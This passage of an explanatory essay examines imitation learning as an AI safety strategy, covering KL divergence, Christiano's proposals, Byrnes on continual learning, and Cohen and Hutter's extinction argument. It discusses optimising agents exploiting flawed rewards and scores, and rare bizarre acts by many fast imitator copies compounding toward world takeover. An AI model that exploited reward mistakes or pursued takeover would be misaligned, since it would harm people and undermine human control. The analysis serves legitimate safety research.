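Suppose a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the other 5%. A robot can knock the pile over exactly as the person does, but it needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks. If the robot ever stacks them, its KL divergence from the person, KL(π ‖ τ), is infinite, because the person never stacks them that slowly. By this measure, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time, which gives a divergence of log 20, or about 3.0, because the person knocks it over on 5% of attempts.

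A different measure could treat slow stacking as close to fast stacking and so favour success. But somebody would then have to decide which differences matter, because a seven-second difference is unimportant when stacking blocks but could be very important for an ambulance.

Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximisation, either by inferring a reward from the person's behaviour or by having people score how well the robot's actions reproduce what they intended. Both methods bring back optimisation and the danger that the robot will exploit mistakes in the reward or the scores. The safety argument for imitation is also weaker when the robot can't match a person, because it may then do things the person would never do. What it does depends on how its training weighs different kinds of mismatch.

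### The ceiling on skill

An imitator can outperform its demonstrators by averaging out their errors, but this does not give it methods that none of them used. Christiano suggests raising this limit by having the imitator copy a person who works with an AI assistant. For example, the person might choose where each block goes while the assistant controls the robot's hand. But if engineers trained the assistant to maximise a reward, the demonstrations may reflect its optimisation as well as the person's judgement.

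People also improve, and an imitator may not be able to copy that. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, imagines a man, Joe, who spends a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Byrnes argues that a language model can imitate Joe as he was before or after the month, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field. Joe's brain changes as he learns, while the trained model's parameters stay fixed. Engineers have to run a learning algorithm to find out what a long course of learning would produce, which means doing more than imitation.

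Readers replied that a model can write notes and read them later, so that its understanding builds up in the text. Byrnes doubts that notes are enough and proposes an experiment. Engineers would train a model on data with nothing related to linear algebra, then give it textbooks on the subject and see whether it could make further progress. Byrnes predicts that it could not, but nobody had run the experiment at the time.

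If Byrnes is right, an imitator that keeps learning needs some objective besides imitation, and Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover an agent with such an objective. For example, a Pac-Man agent that first copies players who never eat ghosts will probably start eating ghosts if it then learns from the game's score.

Developers already add optimisation to imitation. Cohen and colleagues described the leading language models of 2025 as reinforcement learning agents built on a purely predictive policy. Wyeth expects a pure imitator to need much more computing power to reach the same ability, and the gap to widen as systems improve. A reader asked what would happen if one company used only imitations of people while a competitor built whatever kind of mind worked best. Wyeth hopes that regulation could restrain the competitor, or that imitated researchers could find safe ways to improve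 themselves. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and to treat imitators separately. Without such a restriction, companies that only imitate people may lose to competitors that also optimise.

### Positions no person has held

An imitator may also face situations for which it has no human example. Suppose engineers run an imitation of an office manager 1,000 times faster than the manager works. A colleague's reply that takes one minute would arrive after the equivalent of about 17 hours. No recording shows how the manager would behave with such delays in every conversation. Wyeth expects a fast copy to drift away from the person it imitates unless it keeps studying them.

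Running many copies of an imitator creates a different problem, because rare behaviour becomes frequent. Suppose an imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something bizarre at each decision and makes 1,000 decisions a day. A single imitator will do it about once in three years, and 10,000 copies will do it about ten times a day. Taking over the world would require many bizarre acts in the right order, but these acts may not be independent. The language model that Cohen and colleagues used as a prior assigned a high probability to more silence once a teacher had been silent for several turns, and an imitator that has done one strange thing may likewise predict another.

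Some people have held great power, so we have some evidence of how people use it. But rivals, colleagues or laws restrained most of them, and their recorded behaviour reflects that restraint. They might have acted differently with nobody watching, just as the man in the park might have walked across the flowerbed if the benches had been empty.

Engineers could gradually increase an imitator's speed, number of copies and authority, and ask people to demonstrate what they would do at each stage. For instance, people could practise managing ten assistants before an imitator managed a hundred. This would give the imitator examples closer to its new situation, but people cannot demonstrate working 1,000 times faster than they do.

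### Avoiding catastrophe and satisfying preferences

Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitation would probably not lead to extinction. Imitation could be safe in this sense and still not give people what they want. An agent that faithfully imitated someone who smokes every day but wants to quit would buy cigarettes. The imitating robot in the park is no threat to humanity, but it tramples the flowers as often as the walkers do.

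Robots that copy people faithfully can even do more harm than the people they copy, because there may be more of them. If 1,000 people a day reach the flowerbed and 5% cross it, that makes 50 crossings a day. If 4,000 robots a day join them and behave the same way, the total rises to 250. Many of the walkers might take more care if they saw the bed wearing away, but the film shows only how they behaved when the bed wasn't wearing away.

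Satisfying preferences can also require behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, which a perfect imitator would not produce. For example, the person with the blocks would like the robot to stack them slowly, and some passengers want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.
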